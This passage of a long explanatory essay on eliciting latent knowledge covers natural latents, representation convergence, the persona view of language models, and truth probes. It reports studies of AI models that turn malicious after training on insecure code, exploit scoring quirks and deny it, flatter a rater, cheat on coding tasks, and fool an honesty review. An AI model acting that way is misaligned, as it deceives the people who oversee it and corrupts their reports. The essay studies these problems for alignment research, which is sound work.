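But the theorem doesn't limit the length of that function. If Bob's latent is X₁ itself, the function has to recognize the diamond from raw pixels. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for why the function would be short. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the two parts share, so a system that has to predict one part from the other through a narrow channel will tend to compute something like it as an intermediate step.

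The assumption of equal predictions is also a serious restriction. If a false screen would fool the owner but the predictor predicts that the screen will rip, their predictions about the later frames differ. Wentworth and Lorell allow learners to differ about other observations, so the result could still cover scenes where both make the same predictions, but ELK is hard in the scenes where the predictor forecasts better than the owner.

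The redundancy condition requires each part to determine the latent, which the coin's exact bias can't satisfy. A looser version requires only that, after you have seen one part, the other adds little information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent meets the looser condition, there is also one that meets the stricter condition, but according to a correction in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw. In August 2026, Lorell closed this gap by using AI systems to produce a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. It shows that the stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's, and others soon reduced that factor to 96. Even at 96, a loose latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a strict one with an error of up to 0.96 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the best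 possible factor is about 2, which would lower that limit to about 0.02 bits.

### The diamond on the screen

Wentworth had sketched an application to the vault in 2022, using an earlier form of the theory. The observed parts are frames of the predicted video, and the summary contains whatever shows up in many of them, such as the look of the wall, the lighting and the diamond. Given that summary, most frames are roughly independent of each other. The summary leaves out anything visible only in frames 192 and 193.

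If the diamond has a tiny flaw that is visible in an early frame, the predictor should predict the flaw in later frames too. But suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a simulated diamond without the flaw. The early frames no longer help to predict its pixels. The simulated diamond may look the same from one frame to the next, which makes it an abstraction too, but a different one from the real diamond.

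In an invented example, the predictor gives a 5% probability, before seeing any video, that a flaw will be visible in frame 500. Under a harmless plan, seeing the flaw in frame 10 raises this to 99%, but under the plan with the screen it stays at 5%. The owner could conclude, without understanding the theft, that the diamond in frame 500 is not the one in frame 10. The test also needs no human labels of tampering, so a human simulator has nothing to imitate.

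It fails if the copy is perfect, as Wentworth's description of the case implies. A thief who replays old footage of the real diamond would reproduce the flaw, and the early frames would predict the later ones just as well. The predictor might still represent the replay in another way, for instance because it expects the lighting to stop changing, but someone would have to know to look for that.

Wentworth raises the more basic difficulty that an efficient predictor may never compute what is happening off screen, because it only has to predict the video. In that case, it has no latent knowledge of the real diamond's location to elicit. Wentworth suggests using the predictor's physics instead. The rule that relates an object's positions at three successive moments is itself an abstraction, which can be estimated from many different sets of frames. A researcher might extract this rule and use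 it to simulate the hidden part of the scene. The answer would be a new inference from the predictor's model of the world, and it would be only as good as that model is for scenes it never had to predict.

Apart from the computation required, the biggest open problem Wentworth identified was that the method produces a single summary that doesn't separate the diamond from the wall, or the diamond's shape from its position. Wentworth hoped to separate them by repeatedly redrawing parts of the video from the predictor's distribution. Redrawing the diamond's pixels more often than the rest should make information about the diamond fade faster, which would show which part of the summary describes the diamond. The mathematics for this was unfinished.

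Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, deals with separate pieces more directly. It gives a model many latents, each attached to a particular subset of the observations. In the vault, the latent for the lighting would be attached to every frame, and the latent for a passing guard only to the frames that show the guard. Eisenstat proves that if two models are both as economical as possible for every subset at once, each latent in one is a function of the latents in the other that are attached to the same subset or to larger sets containing it. Separate latents better match how people use words, since people have separate words for diamonds and walls. However, the proof assumes that both models are this economical, and a trained network may not be.

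### Evidence that learners share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's first piece of evidence is that children can learn a new word from a handful of examples. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick out a group from 1,000 objects, and learning whether one object belongs to the group provides at most 1 bit of information. Learning an arbitrary group would therefore take 1,000 examples. Five examples can distinguish at most 32 candidates, so the child must have narrowed the possibilities down to very few before hearing the word. If the model's concepts were already in place, a reporter would need just as few examples, because it would only have to learn which concept goes with which word.

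This supports the claim that people share concepts with one another. As evidence that people and AI also share concepts, Wentworth and Lorell cite research that breaks language models' internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Other researchers have found the same features and small circuits in different image networks. But people are most likely to notice and report the features they recognize, so these findings are weak evidence of how much of a network is unfamiliar.

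The best-known claim about convergence between AI models is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the underlying world, even when they differ in architecture or when one learns from images and the other from text. The original evidence was that more capable models had more similar representations.

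There are several ways to measure such similarity. One is to give 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model, find each item's 10 nearest neighbors in each model, and count how many neighbors the two lists share. Two unrelated models would share an average of 0.1 neighbors per item. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that raw similarity scores can rise simply because models are bigger. Width can raise scores because random points in a space with very many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two wide networks with nothing in common can appear to have the same overall arrangement. Depth can also raise them. If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match, two 12-layer models give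 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores from randomly paired items, as if someone had shuffled the captions. The rise in overall similarity with model scale largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbors remained significant, even between image and text models, but agreement about how far apart those neighbors are did not. They proposed a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures that held up after the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in the scale at which they compare it.

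Shared neighborhoods still help translation. If both models place a photograph of a diamond, or its caption, near other gems, they group things in similar ways, and grouping is much of what concepts are for. But if the overall arrangements differ, there may be no single simple transformation that maps one model's concepts onto another's. A translator might then need separate rules for different subjects, which would make it longer. These studies also compare models only with each other, so they don't show how closely the models resemble people.

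Shared data could explain much of the agreement, since image models learn from photographs that people chose to take and language models learn from what people chose to write. This counts against the idea that the world alone forces learners to converge. It matters less for a language model's reporter, which can use a shared concept wherever it came from, but it suggests that the match may be poor for subjects on which people have produced little data. The kind of input matters too. Unlike people, some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, possibly because they learn from still pictures, while people evolved to see things move. Wentworth points to another possible reason, that the architecture of these networks favors repeating patterns.

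### Concepts that a stronger model might outgrow

Apart from the tree argument, Gao became less optimistic about shared concepts partly because natural abstractions can't be the best way to predict with unlimited computing power. Simulating every molecule of air would be better. So even if models become more humanlike as they improve, they must eventually become less so. Gao thinks it plausible but doubtful that models will still be humanlike when they become capable enough to be dangerous.

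Wentworth replies that no real system will be anywhere near that limit soon. Simulating even a liter of air would mean tracking about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Cameras also don't record where the molecules are, and chaos magnifies any uncertainty about their positions. A predictor with ordinary sensors therefore couldn't use most of the detail in a molecular simulation even if it had the computing power to run one.

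This is a good answer to the molecular example but a weaker one to the worry behind it. Without tracking individual molecules, a model can still depart from human concepts by using summaries that are as compact as ours but different. Wentworth expects people to be able to understand such concepts, much as someone seeing snow for the first time recognizes it as a distinct thing, at least until the hardware is large enough for concepts that don't fit in a human brain. But understanding them might take a lot of work. A physicist from 1800 could have learned quantum mechanics, for example, but not from a short glossary. Translation would take a lot of work if the reporter had to teach its listener a new subject before every answer.

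Training on text keeps human concepts useful to a language model even if it also develops others, because it must keep predicting sentences that use them. But if the model does its best reasoning in other concepts, as Gao fears, training links those to the human ones only where that reasoning helps predict what someone wrote. Gao also warns against reading too much into experiments on current models. Even if models' concepts have so far become more humanlike with every increase in size, the trend could reverse before models are powerful enough for it to matter.

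### Correct use without a short translation

Gao at first treated applying human concepts correctly in new situations as nearly the same property as having a compact direct translator, but later concluded that a model can have the first without the second. Gao's example is a model that extends human concepts to new cases as people would want, but whose internal state is so obscure that it is very hard to translate into human terms.

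Suppose, for example, that the predictor always gets the consequences of stealing a diamond from a vault right. It predicts that the alarm will go off when the diamond leaves and that the thief's bag will sag under the weight. But it tracks the diamond by combining thousands of small signals, in a different way for each camera angle and type of theft, rather than storing "the diamond is gone" in one place. A rule for reading off the diamond's location would have to list all of those combinations. Tests of the predictor's behavior wouldn't reveal this problem, because its predictions would all be correct.

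The translation theorem doesn't rule this out. Wentworth's finding that single neurons can represent trees is better evidence, since a concept stored in one neuron takes very few bits to locate. Such examples show that short translations are common for everyday visual concepts, but not for every fact a person might ask about. Researchers also notice a concept stored in one neuron much more easily than one scattered across thousands.

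Language models also have an advantage over the vault's predictor because they already turn their internal states into words. When a model writes a story in which the cookies are gone, some path in the network leads from its representation of the missing cookies to the sentence about them. A reporter could reuse that path. The path exists because the training text includes stories about missing cookies, so this reply is strongest for the kinds of fact that people regularly write down. It is weaker for facts the model has never had to put into a sentence, such as something it tracks only because it helps predict machine logs.

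### "What people call a tree" is a natural concept too

If all the premises are true and a language model has a simple representation of trees, it probably also has an equally simple representation of what people call trees. Gao's papier-mâché example shows that these are different concepts, and the conditions on natural latents don't favor the first over the second.

If two newspapers investigate a theft from the vault separately, the theft is close to a natural latent over their articles. You can learn what happened from either article, and once you know what happened, one reporter's choice of words tells you little about the other's. But if both newspapers copy the same mistaken police statement, the natural latent is the content of that statement. It accounts for what the articles share, and you can recover it from either one, though you can't learn from them what happened. In the same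 way, a widespread misconception is a natural latent over the many texts that repeat it.

The actual theft might be a natural latent over other observations, such as the empty pedestal and a later insurance claim. Which concept counts as natural therefore depends on which parts of the world the model has to predict, and training on a broad enough range of text favors learning both concepts. This makes the premise about language less helpful than it looks. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* remarked that a model trained on human language will acquire a concept of "human values as people use the term" whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and that this concept is a contradictory mess. People use words such as "tree" far more consistently, but a model that learns these words from usage also learns people's mistakes in using them.

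Wentworth's 2020 argument already had this difficulty, and it involved the same two stages as training a language model. First, a network learns to predict the world and, with luck, forms a simple representation of human values. Then it is trained on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy for what people value, because it comes from an imperfect process, such as people filling in ratings. Wentworth hoped that, because the network already represents human values simply, the second stage would lead it to use that representation and not go on to model the rating process.

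For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy for training to pick up the particular way the ratings go wrong. Wentworth allowed that there may be no data that meets both conditions. According to a reviewer, the first stage helps by reducing the number of labels needed to identify a concept, if the concept is simple to express in terms of what the network has already learned. Some labels are still needed, and somebody has to supply them.

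Shared concepts may even reduce the number of labeling mistakes the training data can contain before it stops favoring the translator. In an earlier invented example, the translator was 30,000 bits shorter than a full model of human reasoning, so it would still be favored after thousands of mistakes. If the network already represents both trees and what people call trees, a reporter needs only a short pointer to either. Suppose the pointer to real trees is 20 bits shorter, and each convincing fake labeled as a tree adds 10 bits to the translator's total. Two such labels would cancel its advantage. Careless mistakes count against both reporters and don't change the comparison, so the important mistakes to keep out are the ones people make consistently.

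Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values, and only a 10–20% chance that, if they did, the second round of training would use it. That made the whole path about 10% likely to work. Wentworth later explained being more confident that networks would represent the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and raised the estimate for those to at least 85%. Wentworth was much less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, since they vary more between cultures. A reporter that answers questions about diamonds needs only concepts of things, so the first stage should be easier for ELK than for learning values.

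The second stage has no similar advantage. One commenter on Wentworth's argument said that a very good predictor would probably have several concepts of what different groups of people say about values, alongside any concept of the values themselves. If the training data consists of what people say, at least one of the concepts of what people say is likely to fit the data better than a concept of the values would. Wentworth agreed and said that this was basically where the estimate of 10–20% had come from. The commenter also suggested finding the concepts of what people say and temporarily removing them from the network, so that training would have to use what was left. Those concepts might be easier to identify than the truth, though the commenter doubted that the idea would work.

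## Language models as simulators of characters

The arguments so far concern whether training connects a model's answers to its picture of the world or to its picture of what people think. The third view is that the model is like a novelist and the assistant is like one of the novelist's characters. On this view, the assistant's answers depend on what that character would know and be willing to say.

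In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock, a nurse and a burglar, and the laws have no goals even though the nurse and the burglar do. A base model is likewise a rule for continuing text. Repeatedly sampling a token from its predictions and adding it to the text produces characters who make plans and argue, then vanish when the scene changes. The essay calls the rule a simulator and the characters simulacra. When a model replies to a question, the reply may therefore come from a character who is wrong.

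Most later work calls the characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they write. Working out who is speaking makes the rest of a text easier to predict, so pretraining should teach a model to represent personas. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for four personas in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B from different points in pretraining, and found that they emerged early and stayed stable.

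### Predicting an author without simulating one

Yudkowsky (2023) objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be a very different task from producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The author could easily choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. Retracing the author's steps wouldn't help, because the author started with the factors. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to predict.

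Yudkowsky also imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to predict which errors they will make. She makes the same errors when she plays that person on stage, but she is less error-prone than they are.

One commenter replied that this shows only that the training task is prediction, and leaves open how a trained network does it. That seems right, and many defenders of the simulator view make a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky denies. They mean that text sampled from the model unfolds like a simulation, not that the network retraces an author's thoughts, so the two positions are compatible. But the actress comparison matters for latent knowledge because an actress knows things that her character doesn't. If a language model is like her, it has knowledge to translate that a character's sincere answer may leave out.

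### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extend this view to AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If they are right, one can predict what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant would do, given how the model represents that character.

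Much of their evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Nothing in the code mentions either, but a programmer who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is that kind of character. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggested malice, and the model did not become broadly harmful.

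In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States has 38 states. The training examples were about birds, so they were unlikely to erase what the model had learned about the other 12 states. Presumably the model still had that information but didn't use it when answering in its new persona.

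Researchers have also found signs of personas inside models. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one internal feature strongly controls the kind of misbehavior that follows training on bad examples, and it is also active when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

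*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. The Assistant still picked up traits from characters it resembled. This suggests that a model's representations of the Assistant overlap with its representations of people in stories.

Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals at all. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona answers. They report an experiment that counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its task will be a dice problem if a coin lands heads, and working out how to poison a city's water if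 it lands tails. When the model continued the *user's* message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of this test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences thus affected what the model wrote for the user. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters.

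Marks and colleagues also leave open whether their account will hold as post-training grows. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded behavior more likely, can train a network to play expert chess without showing it any human games, so it doesn't need personas. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. They expect personas to fit less well if developers train models on work with no human counterpart, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors.

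### One question, three personas

Sensor data also illustrates latent knowledge. Suppose the manager of a factory gives an assistant three months of readings from a pump and asks, "Will this pump fail in the next week?" From predicting many machine logs, the model has learned that a faint vibration usually precedes a failure, a pattern no engineer has noticed. The model's prediction of next week's readings implies an 80% chance of failure. A good engineer would see only a slightly worn bearing and estimate 20%. The manager, who will rate the answer, has just paid for a repair and hopes to hear that it worked.

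| Persona | Answer | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An informed engineer | "Probably not, about 20%" | What a good engineer would conclude from the readings |
| An expert with access to everything the model knows | "Probably, about 80%" | The model's own prediction |
| An assistant that wants a good rating | "No, the repair worked" | What the manager hopes to hear |

Only the expert with full access is a direct translator, because only the expert's answer always matches the model's own prediction. The engineer is a human simulator, but the simulated human is much better informed than the person watching the vault's video. The assistant that wants a good rating also relies on a model of a person, but it predicts what the manager will approve of, which can differ even from what the manager privately believes.

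The engineer isn't lying, so an honest persona can give a wrong answer to a question that the model has enough information to get right. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025 and lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who sincerely doesn't know. The system still withholds information when it plays Bob, but a test that checks only for signs that the persona is lying could miss this.

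But a model that makes a false statement doesn't always know the truth. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may believe it too. The author has a correct belief to elicit only in the first case. Probing a model while it plays a role is one way to tell these cases apart.

The Assistant can have abilities that no earlier character had, so it could be the expert with full access even though nobody who wrote the training text could read a neural network's predictions. Marks and colleagues give the example of the special syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools. Post-training teaches the syntax, and they interpret this as the model learning that the Assistant knows it. A model could similarly learn that the Assistant reads vibrations better than any engineer. It would still need some way to translate its prediction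 of the log into a sentence about the pump. Thinking in terms of personas adds the question of whether the model portrays the Assistant as someone who has that information.

### Which persona the training data selects

Marks and colleagues compare post-training to updating beliefs on evidence. In its simplest form, the update for two possible personas, A and B, is

odds of A to B after training = odds before training × P(training answers | A) / P(training answers | B).

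Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer persona starts out 99 times as probable as the expert with full access, because the training text contains many engineers and few such experts. If developers train only on questions that engineers answer correctly, both personas give the same answers, so the examples don't favor either one and the odds remain 99 to 1 even after a million examples.

Now suppose the developers wait a week and label each pump by whether it failed. On pumps like the manager's, the expert gives failure a probability of 80% and the engineer gives it 20%. Each failure multiplies the odds in the expert's favor by 4, and each pump that survives divides them by 4. If the expert is right about the rate, each pump adds an average of 1.2 bits of evidence in the expert's favor. Overcoming odds of 99 to 1 takes about 6.6 bits, so six such pumps would usually be enough. It is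 hard to find questions whose answers become known later and on which the personas disagree.

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat post-training as only this kind of update, partly because of the coin experiment. The calculation also assumes that the expert already exists as a possible persona, with translation included.

Human raters can unintentionally favor an assistant that wants a good rating. According to the online post *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, people who choose between two responses are implicitly choosing a persona. But they are usually asked whether a response is helpful, harmless and accurate, which are properties of a single response. A manager who prefers the reassuring answer about the pump may be judging it accurate in good faith, but the choice is still evidence for a character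 who reassures managers.

### Learning truthfulness from reliable authors

A base model receives no labels marking which sentences are true, so it is unclear how it could learn to portray a truthful character. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it learns from groups of authors. Reliable sources tend to agree on certain facts and may share a formal style. A model that recognizes such a group can predict that a member will be right about a new subject, even if no single author is right about everything.

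They first tested whether a model identifies a truthful or untruthful persona before it answers. They gave a small assistant model called Alpaca questions from TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions on which GPT-3 did badly. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, only from Alpaca's activations as it processed the question, whether its answer would be truthful. The best classifier reached an F1 score of about 65% out of 100%. F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. The classifier was no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, and it improved as more of the question appeared.

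This result is modest and has other possible explanations. Some questions contain a false assumption, and the activations may simply reflect that. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the classifier was only detecting subjects on which Alpaca does well. It beat chance within five of the six largest categories, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

They then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterward. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%. Human raters judged 32% of the answers truthful at first, 58% after training on true answers and 7% after training on false ones. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at answering questions.

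Learning that one superstition is false doesn't help a model judge the next one, so the training must have changed something more general. It may have selected a truthful persona. But Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to say "no" more often. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, a change less likely to be due to chance.

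The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained small language models from scratch on artificial arithmetic text, controlling who said what. Each line named a speaker and gave an equation with a made-up operator. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one.

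The training data contained equations from seven speakers, A to G, with four operators. Speakers D to G never appeared with the fourth operator, and G usually gave true answers with the other three. In one version of the data, A and B were usually right about all four operators, and C was usually wrong about all four. The model trained on this version tended to give true answers when completing G's equations with the fourth operator. In the other version, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, with little overlap. G was as accurate as before, but the model tended to complete G's equations with false answers for the fourth operator, because the speaker most similar to G was wrong about that operator.

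Both versions contained true answers for every operator. In the second, no group of speakers was reliable on every operator, so the model had no truthful persona to assign to G. Whether truthfulness carried over to a new case therefore depended on the structure of the training data.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for the answers inside the model from the first version. One classifier, given the model's activations just before it answered, recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time, whichever speaker was named, and another recovered the false answer at least 79% of the time. Classifiers for the answer to an unrelated operation were right at most 48% of the time. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the speaker. If large models work this way too, post-training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they output, without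 teaching them new facts.

The persona in these experiments resembles the informed engineer more than the expert with full access. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts agree on. They also say that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not generalize to subjects on which its training data contains no true statements. G could be right about the fourth operator only because A and B had already used it correctly. Unlike ordinary text, the experiments also named each speaker and made the true and false answers equally easy to compute.

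### A second persona that discloses what the first withholds

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to create a persona that would disclose what the usual Assistant conceals. They put this persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the model answers a user. They then switch it on and add a short text that starts a review, such as an announcement that the model's personality has changed and that it should now honestly consider whether it did anything wrong. The review ends with a verdict of "pass" or "fail" and never goes back into the conversation, so it can't affect the model's answers.

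The researchers saw that if an outside reviewer could write the training reviews from the model's replies alone, the adapter could learn to predict that reviewer and so become a human simulator. To prevent this, they had each model answer the same request under two sets of hidden instructions. One set was neutral, and the other encouraged a fault, for instance by telling the model not to upset a user who had asked for criticism of an essay. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews after reading both replies and both sets of instructions. The final data set had 28,321 examples from 11 topics.

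The main test used a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit made-up quirks in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. One quirk was that the system rewarded answers that gave the population of any country they mentioned. Since the quirks were fictional, an outside reviewer would have no reason to connect a stray population figure with cheating. Dietz and colleagues tested the reviewers on replies, half of which exploited a quirk.

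| Reviewer | Exploiting replies it flagged | Clean replies it passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Original Llama, reading the replies from outside | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Corrupted model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

An adapter trained without any examples from topics related to this kind of cheating also reached 96.0%. The written reviews often named the specific quirk. When Dietz and colleagues switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about hidden objectives, the model often reported having the quirks and sometimes listed several. The original Llama could detect that a reply looked odd, but it had no way to identify the cause.

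This is good evidence that one persona can disclose information that another withholds, but weaker evidence that the adapter reads what the model was computing when it wrote a particular reply. In the most accurate version, the adapter is also on while the model rereads the conversation, so it changes the activations it is supposed to report on. Leaving those activations untouched reduced overall accuracy to 84.8% with one set of training data and 87.3% with another. The adapter could also score well by using what the corrupted model had learned about the quirks in general and checking whether the reply fits one.

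Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the adapter relied on surface clues. They trained one copy of a smaller model, Gemma, on reviews of its own replies, and another on reviews of replies by a different model, Qwen. They then swapped the hidden instructions, pairing replies written under neutral instructions with the biased instructions and vice versa. This reduced the first copy's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points and the second's by 4.5. The second copy had no earlier reasoning of its own to report, so its loss should come only from surface clues and after-the-fact guesses. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's access to its own reasoning. This estimate is approximate because it assumes surface clues matter equally for both copies.

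The adapter was 90.6% accurate on topics left out of training, compared with 81.0% for simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. But it was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless it had trained on examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the second persona has nothing to disclose. Most of the numerical results come from one corrupted model, and the researchers trained each version of the 70B model only once. An automated attacker that targeted the review directly got a false "pass" after about four attempts on average. Adding a short warning to the text that starts the review made one of the two models tested much harder to fool.

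The adapter's separate *persona* may not matter much. The adapter did about as well when Dietz and colleagues replaced the announcement of a new personality with a user's demand for a review and trained it to match. The secrets were also invented by people, who could easily put them into words, which isn't true of the pump's unnoticed vibration or the vault's unfamiliar theft.

### How much of a default survives later training

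If pretraining makes some personas more likely than others, developers might be able to change the default persona by changing the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI behavior by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI. They measured misalignment as the percentage of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action out of two options. For example, one choice was between making a successor model loyal to its developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the current model's goals.

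With ordinary training text, the base model scored 45%. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding generated documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. Documents in which they behave badly raised it to 51%. Many of the added documents described situations similar to those in the test, but the good examples also reduced the score from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The bad examples had no effect on the score for those questions.

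All the models then went through the same post-training, which used example conversations and pairs of better and worse responses. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model that had read the good examples scored 9%, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The bad examples had a less predictable effect, as the model that had read them scored better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

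OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same idea on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

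On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the unchanged copy. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. Outside the situations in the documents, further reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the documents did.

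These results conflict less than they first appear to. Both teams found an effect on questions that resemble the documents, but OpenAI also tested situations less like them. OpenAI used much less text, about 340 million tokens added after pretraining, while Tice and colleagues spread 5.5 billion throughout training. The researchers suggest that more text, or text added earlier, might have a more lasting effect. Post-training also differed, since Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is a large part of how developers now train their most capable models. For such models, OpenAI's result is the better guide, and it suggests that a default set by pretraining can become unimportant in situations unlike those in the text that set it.

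Neither study tests whether a model translates what it knows or simulates what a person would say. Both test which actions a model chooses, and a person could judge every one of those choices without knowing anything that only the model knows. A model could therefore score 0% for misalignment and still answer the question about the pump as the engineer would. Researchers could test whether a model reports its latent knowledge by default by adding training documents in which an AI reports patterns that its readers had missed. They would then put the model through the usual post-training and ask it about pumps whose failures show up only in later readings.

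## Experiments on truth and stated belief inside models

When a model answers the question about the pump as an engineer would, its answer alone doesn't show whether it computed a better forecast. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Their usual tool is a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using only these numbers.

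To build one, a researcher runs many statements, such as "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru", through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. If φ(x) is the list of activations for statement x, the probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only θ and b, so the model itself doesn't change. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and statements that lie further along it get higher scores.

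The competing views predict different probe readings when a model speaks for someone who is wrong. If a model represents only what various speakers believe, as Dearnaley first proposed, every probe reads some speaker's beliefs, so the score for "the Earth orbits the Sun" should fall when the model plays an ancient astronomer. If the model also keeps a separate record of what is true, as the story of the missing cookies suggests, some probe should keep scoring the statement as true even while the model's answers contradict it. Finding the astronomer's beliefs in the activations as well wouldn't count against a separate record, because a model with such a record would still need to represent those beliefs to play the part. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used linear probes on the language model Mistral-7B to read beliefs from the perspectives of different agents.

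### A search that needs no labels

Ordinary truth probes are trained on statements that people have labeled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It takes a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and runs it through the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the probe might simply detect which word came last. Finally, it looks for the weights that minimize the average over all questions of

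[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency condition, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence. Without it, a probe that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would have zero loss. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

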